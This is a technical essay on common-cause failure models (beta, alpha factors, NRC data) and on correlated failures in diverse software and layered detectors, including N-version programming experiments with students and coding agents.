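Every layer has a miss rate of 10%, and the group in each row is the system's only protection. The right-hand column never falls below 1. For n layers the joint miss rate is βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. Each new layer shrinks only the second term, so the joint miss rate can never go below βp, here 1%, however many layers the owner adds. The third layer still catches about 40% of what gets past the first two, but the fourth catches only 6% of what remains.

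Reducing β works better than adding layers. If the owner halves β to 0.05, perhaps by replacing the common supplier or retraining C with different material, three layers let through about 0.59 successful attacks a year, fewer than any number of layers would let through at β = 0.1.

Shared causes also increase the probability of joint failure by a larger factor when the components are more reliable. Dividing the formula by p² shows that two components fail together β/p + (1 − β)² times as often as they would if they failed independently. With β = 0.1, this ratio is 1.81 when each component has a miss rate of 10%, and about 101 when each fails once in 1,000 demands. Nuclear equipment usually has a failure rate much closer to one in 1,000 than the detectors do, which helps explain why nuclear engineers have put so much work into these models.

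### Multiple Greek letters and alpha factors

For more than two components, the beta factor model is crude, because it treats every shared cause as one that disables the whole group. A bad batch of bearings might stop two pumps and leave the third, which came from another batch, running. The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component. Beta becomes the share of a component's failures that involve at least one partner. Gamma (γ) is the share of those that involve at least two partners, delta (δ) the share of those that involve at least three, and so on. For three components this gives

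Q₁ = (1 − β)Q, Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Q, Q₃ = βγQ

The factor of one half appears because failures that involve exactly one partner divide equally between two possible partners. Setting γ to 1 gives the beta factor model.

Suppose A, B and C have β = 0.1 as before, but only half of their shared failures reach all three, so γ = 0.5. Then Q₃ is 0.005, half the previous figure. Other combinations, such as a shared failure of A and B while C misses independently, add about 0.0014. The three together miss about 0.64% of attempts, so 0.64 attempts succeed a year instead of 1.07. The beta factor model is therefore conservative for large groups, and an analyst with the data to estimate γ can claim somewhat more credit.

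Getting that data is awkward because the Greek letters are shares of component failures, while plants record events, and one event may involve several components. The alpha factor model works from the events directly. In a group of m components, α_k is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

where n_k is the number of events that took out k components. If a plant's paired pumps have had 100 failure events, 98 of which hit one pump and 2 of which hit both, then α₁ is 0.98 and α₂ is 0.02. Analysts sometimes count an event as less than one, when they doubt that the failures really had a common cause or that every component had fully failed.

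An alpha factor isn't quite a beta factor, even for a pair. The 100 events above include 102 pump failures, of which 4 occurred in shared events, so β is 4/102, or about 0.039. That is nearly twice α₂. The conversion also depends on how the plant tests its pumps. If workers test both on the same day, 0.039 is right. If they test one pump at a time in rotation, and check the other as soon as one fails, they have twice as many occasions on which to discover a shared fault. Two discoveries then imply half the probability, and β comes out equal to α₂. Ma and colleagues give general formulas for both schemes. With rotating tests, the chance that one particular set of k components fails from a shared cause is

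Q_k = α_k Q / C(m − 1, k − 1)

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways of choosing a component's k − 1 companions from the other m − 1.

In the NRC's figures for failures to keep running after starting, in a group of four emergency diesel generators, one generator fails alone in 98.7% of events, two fail in 0.71%, three in 0.46% and all four in 0.15%. Only about one shared failure in nine disables the whole group, whereas the beta factor model assumes that all of them do. Shared failures still account for most of the chance of losing all four generators. The NRC puts the chance that a common cause disables all four at 4.6 in 100,000. Its figures imply that a single generator fails about 3% of the time, so if failures were independent, all four would fail together less than once in a million demands.

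### What the American event data show

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at American reactors for the NRC and uses it to update the alpha factors every five years. In a 2026 conference paper, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues from the laboratory and the NRC reported how the number of events had changed. The table is based on their paper. In a "complete" event, every component in the group failed.

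| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The last period is a year shorter than the others, but the annual rate still fell by a factor of ten. Some of the remaining events may not have been failures. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) point out in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* that 53 of the events from 2006 to 2020 were settings that had drifted outside their permitted range, which may not have stopped the equipment from working.

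Having fewer shared failures is good for reactor safety, but it leaves less data for estimating how likely they are. By the usual rule for random counts, a total of 164 events has a standard error of about 8%, while a total of 13 has one of about 28%. The analysts also have to spread those 13 events over pumps, valves, generators and other equipment, each of which can fail in several ways. Most of the resulting categories contain no shared failures, so the formula for α gives zero for them, which is implausibly low.

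The laboratory therefore uses Bayesian estimation. It starts with a prior, an initial estimate drawn from a wider pool of equipment, and adjusts it using the record of the component in question. Suppose the prior carries the same weight as having seen one shared event in 50 failures. If a type of valve has failed 30 times, never jointly, the new estimate is 1 in 80. If it has failed 3,000 times, never jointly, the estimate is 1 in 3,050. The estimate for the valve with 30 failures depends mostly on the prior, and as shared events become rarer, so will more of the published factors. In the 2020 update, the general prior was based on events from 1997 to 2015, and the adjustment on events from 2006 to 2020. Events from 2006 to 2015 were used in both steps, which would tend to make the estimates look more certain than they are.

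The prior also depends on which components' data are pooled. The laboratory found that priors based on pumps alone or generators alone were 40% to 70% lower than the general prior, while those for valves were 20% to 100% higher. Priors for strainers, the screens that keep debris out of the cooling water, were two to three times higher. Neighbouring strainers draw from the same river or sea, so whatever blocks one is likely to block the others. At one site in July 2006, strainers at both reactors plugged or stopped working repeatedly within eight days.

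In such cases, analysts must decide how far a group should extend. Two reactors on one site may have identical generators, each able to supply the other reactor. Some of the NRC's models apply the ordinary alpha factors to all of them together. NRC staff reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found only 10 that had affected similar equipment at two reactors. They now advise multiplying the shared-failure factors by 0.1 for groups that span two reactors, until better estimates exist. For four generators divided between two reactors, this lowers the chance that all four fail from a common cause from 46 in a million to 4.6 in a million. The multiplier is a judgement informed by ten events, and the staff recommend checking how much the result depends on it.

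### The dispute over splitting factors by cause

An ordinary alpha factor averages over all causes of failure. Operators of American nuclear plants object when the NRC uses this average to judge a particular lapse. If a component fails because of a lapse at the plant, the NRC recalculates the plant's risk using a higher probability that the component's counterparts also fail. According to the NRC, that increase often accounts for a substantial part of the lapse's assessed importance, so the choice of factor can determine how serious the lapse appears.

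The operators' argument is that the NRC usually knows what went wrong. If damp ruined the controls of one pump, the chance that its partner has failed as well should depend on how often damp affects both pumps. Cases in which a technician misadjusted both are irrelevant. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, proposed a way to separate the causes, and Idaho National Laboratory developed it into a set of cause-specific factors. Analysts sort failure events into five groups (component, design, environment, human and other) and calculate α within each. For two motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report these values, among others:

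| Cause | Two-component alpha factor |
|---|---|
| All causes | 0.0107 |
| Design | 0.0152 |
| Human | 0.0194 |
| Environment | 0.0347 |

About one failure event in 93 disables both pumps when analysts count all causes, but about one in 29 does when the cause is environmental. All three specific factors shown here exceed the general one, which is possible because the general factor is an average weighted by the number of failures from each cause. For example, if 11 of 1,000 failure events are shared, the overall factor is 1.1%. If 100 of those events are environmental and 4 of the 100 are shared, the environmental factor is 4%. The other 900 events include 7 shared ones, a factor of about 0.8%.

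Splitting by cause can therefore disadvantage the industry that asked for it. A plant whose pump failed through wear would probably get a factor lower than the general one, but a plant whose pump failed through damp would get one more than three times the general factor. For some equipment, the environmental factor is up to 16 times the general factor.

Much of the criticism of cause-specific factors now comes from within the industry. Wishart works for EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and Kiper and Beckton work for the reactor maker Westinghouse. Their main objection is that a failure rarely has one cause, while the database records only one. They cite a case from the NRC's own guidance in which a pump failed because of high humidity. A steam leak had filled the room with moisture, and maintenance staff had not properly sealed the pump's control cabinet. The database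 would normally record humidity, the cause nearest to the failure. But a reviewer could fairly blame the maintenance, and the leak must also have had a cause.

The coding is also inconsistent. For one shared event, the database lists the cause as an installation error, but it lists the cause of the two component failures in that event as an inadequate procedure. Using the second cause instead of the first moves the event from the design group to the human group. With so few events, recoding one can change a factor considerably.

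The database contains about 438 single failures with no known cause but only 2 shared ones. Wishart and colleagues suggest that analysts may investigate shared failures more thoroughly. If so, many single failures caused by damp or bad maintenance are missing from those categories, which makes the categories' alpha factors too high. Some of the difference between the alpha factors for known causes and the average may therefore come from the record-keeping.

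The resulting uncertainty is sometimes very large. Risk analysts describe it with an error factor, the ratio of an estimate's 95th percentile to its median. Wishart and colleagues found an error factor above 20 in about a quarter of the cause-specific entries, above 100 in 13%, and above 10,000 in 5%. They would treat any entry with an error factor above 20 as undetermined and ask for expert judgement instead. In the pump figures, knowing the cause changed the estimate roughly threefold, a correction that means little if the corrected estimate could be wrong by a factor of 20.

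Wishart and colleagues also question whether the most strongly shared failures belong in these models. For extreme environmental stress, such as a surge of debris at the water intake, the two-component alpha factor is 0.219, about ten times the average. But these failures do not occur at random times, because the debris that clogs the strainers can also force the reactor to shut down, which is when it needs cooling. The researchers would instead model the clogged strainers as a consequence of the debris.

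The laboratory also has reservations about cause-specific factors. Ma and colleagues warned in 2021 that dividing scarce data by cause would leave many categories with no shared events, so prior assumptions would largely determine the results. By 2026, the laboratory had also found that its cause categories often did not match the lapses the NRC was judging, and that the cause-specific factors pooled data from very different kinds of equipment. It now recommends dividing the data by component type, both in general plant models and when assessing particular events. It is still evaluating cause-specific factors but plans no further research on them.

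The operators are right in principle, because an analyst who knows the cause of a failure should use that knowledge. But the causes in the records are often guesses, while the type of component that failed is known. Dividing the data by component type also captures some of the information about cause, since the strainers' high factors largely reflect their exposure to the environment. Bäckström and colleagues likewise consider the American coding by cause too weak to support separate factors, and report that in practice analysts use the ordinary alpha factor model.

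### From pumps to software

An analyst who needs a β for detectors A and B might be tempted to borrow one from the nuclear tables. With the pump factor of 0.0107, the two detectors would jointly miss 1.09% of attempts, and if C is independent, there would be 0.109 successes a year. This is so close to the baseline of 0.1 that the analyst could reasonably conclude that dependence hardly matters.

The borrowed figure would have little to do with the detectors, because it describes how often causes such as wear, damp and poor maintenance stop two pumps rather than one. Even within a power station, β differs severalfold between pumps and strainers. Software fails through mistakes in its design, not through wear or damp, so if A and B were two copies of one deterministic program, β would be 1. If separate teams wrote them, β would depend on how far the teams' mistakes coincide and on whether some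 attempts are hard for any detector to recognise. Pump records contain no information about either.

The standard models also require every component in a group to have the same failure probability and every pair to be equally closely linked. Two classifiers and a human reviewer do not meet these requirements. Bäckström and colleagues describe a more flexible version in which the analyst enters the probability of each joint failure directly. The components then no longer have to be alike, but the analyst still has to find the probabilities.

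These models also cannot represent detectors that cover each other's weaknesses. The lowest joint failure rate the beta formula allows is p², when β is zero. The ordinary and infrared cameras described earlier, which fail in opposite conditions, would fail together much less often than that. An analyst who used the beta factor would give the pair too little credit.

Nuclear engineers also face this problem as they replace older control equipment with digital systems. Ma and colleagues distinguish between two types of failure that people call common-cause in this setting. In the first, redundant channels that run the same software fail together, as redundant pumps can. In the second, a single digital system that controls several pieces of equipment fails and disables them all. They advise analysts to show the second type of dependence explicitly in the fault tree instead of covering it with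 an alpha factor. For example, if A and B both relied on one login service, the fault tree should include that service as a separate component. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC asked the laboratory to explore whether operating experience could support common-cause figures for digital equipment, and the work was still unfinished in July 2026.

The counting method transfers to detectors better than the figures do. In the earlier example, A and B each missed 10 of 100 attempts, and 5 of those were the same. So 15 attempts got past at least one detector and 5 of those got past both, which makes α₂ one third, about 31 times the pump factor.

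## Why separately built safeguards miss the same cases

Detectors A and B could come from different companies, run on different servers and share no code, and still miss the same attempts, because some attempts are harder to catch than others. For example, a fraudulent payment that closely imitates a customer's usual ones is likely to get past any detector. An analyst who looks for a shared part to put in the fault tree will find none, because the two detectors are linked through the cases they face.

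### A model of shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee modeled this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They treated programs written by separate teams for the same task as random picks from all the programs such teams might have produced. The chance that a randomly picked program fails on a given input is called θ (theta). For a detector, θ is the chance of missing a particular attempt, so it is higher for attempts that are harder to detect.

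The model assumes that for any one attempt, A and B succeed or fail independently. The chance that both miss it is therefore θ × θ. Averaging over all attempts gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average over attempts and Var for the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from one attempt to another. The first term on the right is the ordinary product of the two miss rates. Because a variance is never negative, the joint miss rate is at least that product, and it exceeds the product whenever some attempts are harder than others.

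Suppose that 90% of attempts are easy, with a 4% chance of getting past each detector, and 10% are hard, with a 64% chance.

| Type of attempt | Attempts a year | Misses by each detector | Misses by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 3.6 | 0.144 |
| Hard | 10 | 6.4 | 4.096 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 4.24 |

Each detector still misses 10% of attempts overall, but 4.24% of attempts get past both, compared with the 1% expected if their misses were independent. B catches 90% of all attempts but only 58% of those A misses, because most of those are hard and B is bad at hard attempts too. If C independently misses 10% of the remainder, an average of 0.424 attempts succeed each year, about four times the baseline.

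Statisticians often summarise this kind of overlap with phi (φ), the correlation between two controls' failures when each case scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Two controls that miss exactly the same cases have a φ of 1, and independent ones have a φ of 0. For two detectors that each miss a share p of attempts,

φ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

which here is (0.0424 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.36.

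Reviewer C may also struggle with the hard attempts. If C has the same two miss rates as the detectors, 2.63% of attempts get past all three layers, and 2.63 succeed each year. Each further layer of this kind helps less, because nearly all the attempts that reach it are hard and it misses 64% of those. Its risk reduction factor therefore drops towards 1.6. The joint miss rate still keeps falling as layers are added, whereas in the beta factor model it has a fixed floor.

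The same effect applies to equipment. Littlewood generalised an earlier model in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, in which the chance that a component fails varies with its operating conditions. If two pumps are both more likely to fail on hot days, they will fail together more often than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates, even if heat never breaks both in a single event.

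### When different methods beat independence

The formula above uses one θ for both detectors, which is reasonable if two teams have similar training and work in similar ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989) let the difficulty of a case depend on the method. If A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, then

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the attempts that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If it is zero, the ordinary product is correct. If it is negative, the pair does better than two independent controls would. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, even if the covariance is not negative, the pair can do no worse than Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

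In the running example, suppose a tenth of attempts are hard for A and a tenth are hard for B, but not necessarily the same attempts.

| Attempts hard for both | Joint miss rate of A and B | Successes a year, with C independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64% | 0.064 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 2.44% | 0.244 |
| 10% | 4.24% | 0.424 |

Ten percent of attempts are hard for detector A, and ten percent are hard for detector B. If 1% of attempts are hard for both, the pair performs as well as two independent detectors would, because one in ten of A's hard cases is also hard for B, the same proportion as among all attempts. The pair can do better than that only if A's hard cases are easier than average for B.

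This condition is hard to meet. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the same algebra to AI systems that write software and others that check it, and points out that the covariance cannot be negative if both failure rates rise with one underlying difficulty. A blurred photograph, for example, is harder for every program that reads photographs. The ordinary and infrared cameras described earlier avoid this problem because they fail under different conditions.

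Littlewood and Miller describe a development method as a sequence of decisions, and show that teams who make different decisions are likely to produce programs that behave differently. They also derive the best way to assign methods to versions for certain systems that need only one working version, as the chain of A, B and C does. They find no comparably simple rule for systems that need two working versions out of three.

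### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming, the majority vote among separately written programs mentioned earlier, usually needs two of three programs to be correct. Two failures are enough to defeat that vote, whereas an attempt gets past A, B and C only if all three miss it. In both cases, the calculated benefit depends on how often the programs or safeguards fail together.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher quoted earlier on the Swiss cheese model, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote the versions from one specification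 and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set, because a common set would have weeded out common mistakes. All 27 programs passed. Knight and Leveson then ran them on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

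In some pairs, one program failed on every input that the other failed on. For example, program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 that program 8, from Virginia, failed on. If their failures had been independent, the chance of even one shared failure would have been about one in four. But program 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 inputs and never on the same input as any Virginia program.

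Several of the shared mistakes came from the geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. Knight and Leveson didn't blame either mistake on the specification.

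When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the programmers gave "surprisingly similar" answers. That fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, although the experiment did not measure difficulty separately from failure.

### The dispute with UCLA

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that classroom programmers had written a small program with no prescribed development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited their own experiment, in which teams wrote six versions of a flight control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

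In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. In their own programs, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code had caused failures on the same inputs. They could find no evidence that the UCLA project had tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had tested this with 20 programs and, like Knight and Leveson, had rejected independence.

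They also defended their short specification. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Anyone who wants diverse versions faces this difficulty, because a voter needs outputs it can compare, and the more intermediate results the specification fixes for that purpose, the more alike the programs become.

The reply is convincing on independence. The critics' broader suggestion was that a better development process would reduce the overlap, which remained possible but untested. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that every such experiment, including theirs, had used students, and that nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods. They argued that analysts who assume independence may overstate the reliability of N-version programming, but never claimed that it was useless. Their results indicate that it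 can help a great deal, since three-version systems failed about 40 times per million inputs on average, compared with about 700 for a single program.

### The same experiment with coding agents

AI has made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programs that write and test code. They used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language to write programs from the original specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. The table compares the two experiments. Its estimates for independent triples are based on published failure figures.

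| Measure | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Such inputs expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Mean failures per voting triple | about 40 | 131 |
| Mean expected under independence | about 1 | about 0.3 |

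The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting helped them less. It cut their average number of failures by a factor of about 3, compared with about 18 for the students' programs.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical shortcut. Two of the launch conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than needed to cover them.

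Using different programming languages did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1). The same was true of 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their result the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, noting that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible triples never failed. However, a triple with at least two perfect programs never fails, because they can always outvote the third, and the 27 perfect programs form 10,296 such triples. Diversity among faulty programs can account for only the other 1,548.

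One very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, also accounts for much of the drop in average failures. Without it, the remaining programs average about 173 failures each, not far above the triples' 131. Voting protects well against a single bad program, which is valuable when nobody knows in advance which one is bad. But it does not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs share it. The triples that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average, and the worst failed on 419.

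One specification can't show how common such overlap is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming contest problems. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages under three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest.

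On average, a single solution passed every test for its problem 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three solutions and 91% with five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of the gains the researchers calculated for solutions that fail independently. When all the solutions came from one model, those shares fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the language helped slightly, and changing the style of instruction hardly helped.

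The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three solutions and 69% with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone, GPT-OSS, which succeeded 98% of the time. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97%. An owner with one excellent detector and several mediocre ones could similarly do worse by taking a majority vote than by relying on the excellent one. In a chain where any detector can stop an attempt, adding a weak one does not let more attempts through, though it may raise more false alarms.

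Nogueira and colleagues calculated the gain expected if programs failed independently as though every test were equally hard for a given program, so part of the shortfall comes from varying difficulty rather than from tendencies the models share. This hardly matters to someone using the programs, because both reduce the benefit of redundancy. It matters more to someone trying to improve the programs, who could change the models' tendencies but not the difficulty of the problems.

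Overlap also seemed to increase on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The researchers' correlation score, which is zero under independence, rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. But the real increase is modest, because each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, which would raise the score by nearly half even if φ stayed the same.

They also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. These programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. Programs that appear to fail differently on one set of tests may therefore fail together on another.

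The models in both studies are older or smaller than today's best, and neither study tested detectors. Direct measurements of AI safeguards are a better guide to how much their failures overlap. The programming experiments do show that separate development, even by different people or different models, can leave very large overlaps.

### What a claim of diversity must show

An owner who wants full credit for both controls A and B often starts by pointing out that different companies made them. IEEE 1012, the standard for independent verification of software, similarly asks for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three requirements while licensing the same AI model, or models trained on much the same public data. Separate ownership may be a reason to hope that A and B fail independently, but it doesn't measure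 how often they fail together.

To measure whether A and B fail independently, testers run both on the same cases and divide the joint miss rate by the product of the separate miss rates. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the example with easy and hard attempts, the ratio is 4.24, so B reduces risk by a further factor of 10 / 4.24, or about 2.4, beyond A's factor of 10.

Such a test needs more attempts than a test of B alone. By the rule for clean runs, B must catch at least 29 attempts that A misses, without a failure, to support a full factor of 10 at 95% confidence. Since A misses one attempt in ten, testers need about 290 attempts to get that many. To test C, they need 29 attempts that both A and B have missed. That takes about 2,900 attempts if A and B are independent, and about 680 if both miss the same 4.24% of attempts.

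The test cases must also include the right share of hard attempts. If testers used only the easy attempts from the example, they would find that each detector misses 4% and that both miss 0.16%, exactly the rate expected if the detectors failed independently. They would give B full credit, although B misses 64% of the hard attempts that get past A. If the share of hard attempts later doubled to 20%, perhaps because attackers had noticed what works, the joint miss rate would almost double, to 8.3%. A test report should therefore state how the testers chose the cases and give results for each type separately.

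The evidence has to concern the two detectors in use. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that both models of difficulty describe the average behavior of randomly chosen pairs, not the behavior of a specific pair. For example, among Knight and Leveson's programs, program 20 failed on every input that program 8 got wrong, so it deserves no credit as a backup to program 8.

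A diversity claim is stronger if it comes with an explanation of why B should catch what A misses. Suppose A checks the wording of a payment request and B checks whether the account has paid that recipient before. A well-written imitation could get past A but would not affect B. Such an explanation can't replace the test, but it gives some reason to expect the result to hold for cases the testers did not think of. Testers can also use it to decide where to look for cases that both controls miss, in this example among frauds that involve a familiar recipient.

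Testers need a source of correct answers that the detectors' developers did not use. If the developers and testers share a definition of fraud that leaves out a particular kind, both detectors may let that kind through. The testers will then label those payments as legitimate and won't count them as misses.

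## How the failure of one layer weakens the next

A fault in one part of a system can raise the chance that other parts will fail. For example, detectors A and B could use different methods and tend to miss different attempts, but still fail together when a login service they both need fails. Or B could work well for years and then miss far more attempts in the week that A breaks down.

The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) calls it intersystem dependence when a system's chance of failing depends on whether the systems before it in an accident sequence worked. In the running example, this dependence changes P(B misses | A misses) and P(C misses | A and B miss). An analyst can often find it on a diagram of the system and calculate its effect directly, without a common-cause parameter such as the beta factor.

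### Two detectors and one login service

HSE treats the utilities a protective system needs, such as electricity and compressed air, as part of that system, and expects them to be as dependable as the rest of it. Protection that has to act depends on them most. A pump that must inject emergency coolant needs electricity, while a valve that springs shut when the power fails does not. For software, the equivalents include the network and the credentials that let one program use another.

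Suppose A and B must each log in to an account database before they can check a payment. The login service is down 1% of the time, and payments go through unchecked while it is down. Each detector still misses 10% of attempts overall, so it misses one in 11 while the service is working (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/11 = 0.1).

An event tree can represent this if the login service is its first fork. The later forks then have different probabilities on each branch.

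| Login service | Probability | A misses | B misses, given that A missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.99 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 0.0082 |
| Down | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.0182 |

If C is independent, 100 × 0.0182 × 0.1 = 0.182 attempts succeed a year, nearly double the baseline. More than half of these successes happen during outages, which total less than four days a year.

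A fault tree gives the same figure. "Both detectors miss" sits above an AND gate. Under it, each detector has an OR gate that joins two events, its own mistake and the loss of the login service. If L is the loss of the service and a and b are the detectors' own mistakes, the tree simplifies to

(L or a) and (L or b) = L or (a and b)

A cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the outcome, with no event that could be left out. This tree has two cut sets, L alone and the pair a and b. A cut set with only one member means that a single event can defeat every layer. The analyst must enter L as the same event under both gates. If the analyst enters two separate login failures instead, the calculation gives an outage that affects both detectors the probability of two independent failures coinciding, which is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

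If C also has to log in to see a payment, and has the same miss rates as the detectors, all three miss 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³, or 1.07% of attempts, and 1.07 succeed a year. A beta factor of 0.1 gave almost the same results, because it also attributes a tenth of each layer's failures to a shared cause. Unlike the beta factor, the fault tree identifies that cause, so the owner can address it. The owner could, for example, hold all payments until the login service returns. A and B would then both miss only one attempt in 121, and with C independent there would be 0.083 successes a year, slightly fewer than the baseline. However, every login fault would stop the business. The calculation assumes that outages happen by chance, which is false if an attacker can cause one.

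### False information, extra load and relaxed attention

A layer that fails can mislead the next one. Suppose A attaches a risk score to each payment, and C sees the score. In a test of 100 attempts, C misses 2 of the 90 that A scored as risky and 5 of the 10 that A scored as safe. C's overall miss rate is 7%, down from 10% without the scores. But A would have stopped the 90 anyway, and C now catches only half of the 10 that get past A.

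Nuclear analysts worry about the same problem in control rooms. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, describe crews who form a wrong picture of the plant and then dismiss the readings that would have corrected it. The wrong picture often comes from an earlier fault, such as a misleading instrument or a training simulator that behaves differently from the real plant. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) notes that operators are partly protected because emergency procedures keep sending them back to reassess the situation, and most accidents develop slowly enough for them to correct a mistake. A reviewer who sees each payment once, for a minute, does not have that protection.

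Failure of one layer can also overload another. HSE warns that when an ordinary control system fails, it may place more demands on the safety system behind it, and expects designers to allow for this. If A is out of service for a year, ten attempts reach C instead of one. Leaving A out of the multiplication accounts for these extra attempts, and if C still misses 10%, one succeeds that year. But A may also have been resolving many doubtful payments that turned out to be innocent, and these now join C's queue. If the longer queue raises C's miss rate to 30%, three attempts succeed. That is 30 times as many as when A was working, although A's risk reduction factor was only 10.

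Presley and colleagues describe a tipping point at which new distractions arrive faster than an organisation can deal with them. A response rate measured on a quiet day can therefore greatly overstate the rate under heavy load. To prevent such overload, HSE wants alarm systems to put urgent alarms first and suppress redundant ones, so that operators never receive more than they can act on, even in a severe disturbance.

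The last route is through people's reliance on other layers, and it can occur without a fault in any machine. A reviewer who knows that two detectors have passed a payment has good reason to think it is genuine, and may look less carefully. A's developers may also tolerate more misses because they know that C checks the payments afterwards. Each decision makes sense if the other layer is as good as it used to be. A formal test of C would probably not reveal the problem, because reviewers pay attention when they know they are being tested. Testers would have to plant cases in C's ordinary queue, with the detectors' approvals attached.

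### Five levels of dependence

Nuclear analysts mostly use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook, to estimate how much one human error raises the chance of the next. The analyst first estimates N, the chance that a person fails at a task considered by itself, and then picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the chance of failure when the previous task has failed.

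| Dependence | Formula | If N = 0.1 | If N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 14.4% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

All five formulas have the form d + (1 − d)N, where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. This means the second failure follows automatically in a fraction d of cases, and in the rest the person fails with the usual probability N.

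If C is moderately dependent on the detectors, C's miss rate on the attempts that reach the queue rises from 10% to 22.9%, and 0.229 attempts succeed a year (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.229) instead of 0.1. This example borrows Swain and Guttmann's method for illustration. They wrote about plant operators carrying out one task after another, and nobody has shown that a reviewer who follows two programs is moderately dependent on them.

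The choice of dependence level matters much more for people who rarely make errors. Low dependence raises an error rate of 10% by less than half, but multiplies one of 0.1% by 51. In its 2005 guidance on human reliability analysis, the NRC expected low to moderate dependence to multiply the second error rate by 3 to 10. THERP's formulas give multipliers within that range for some initial error rates and far outside it for others.

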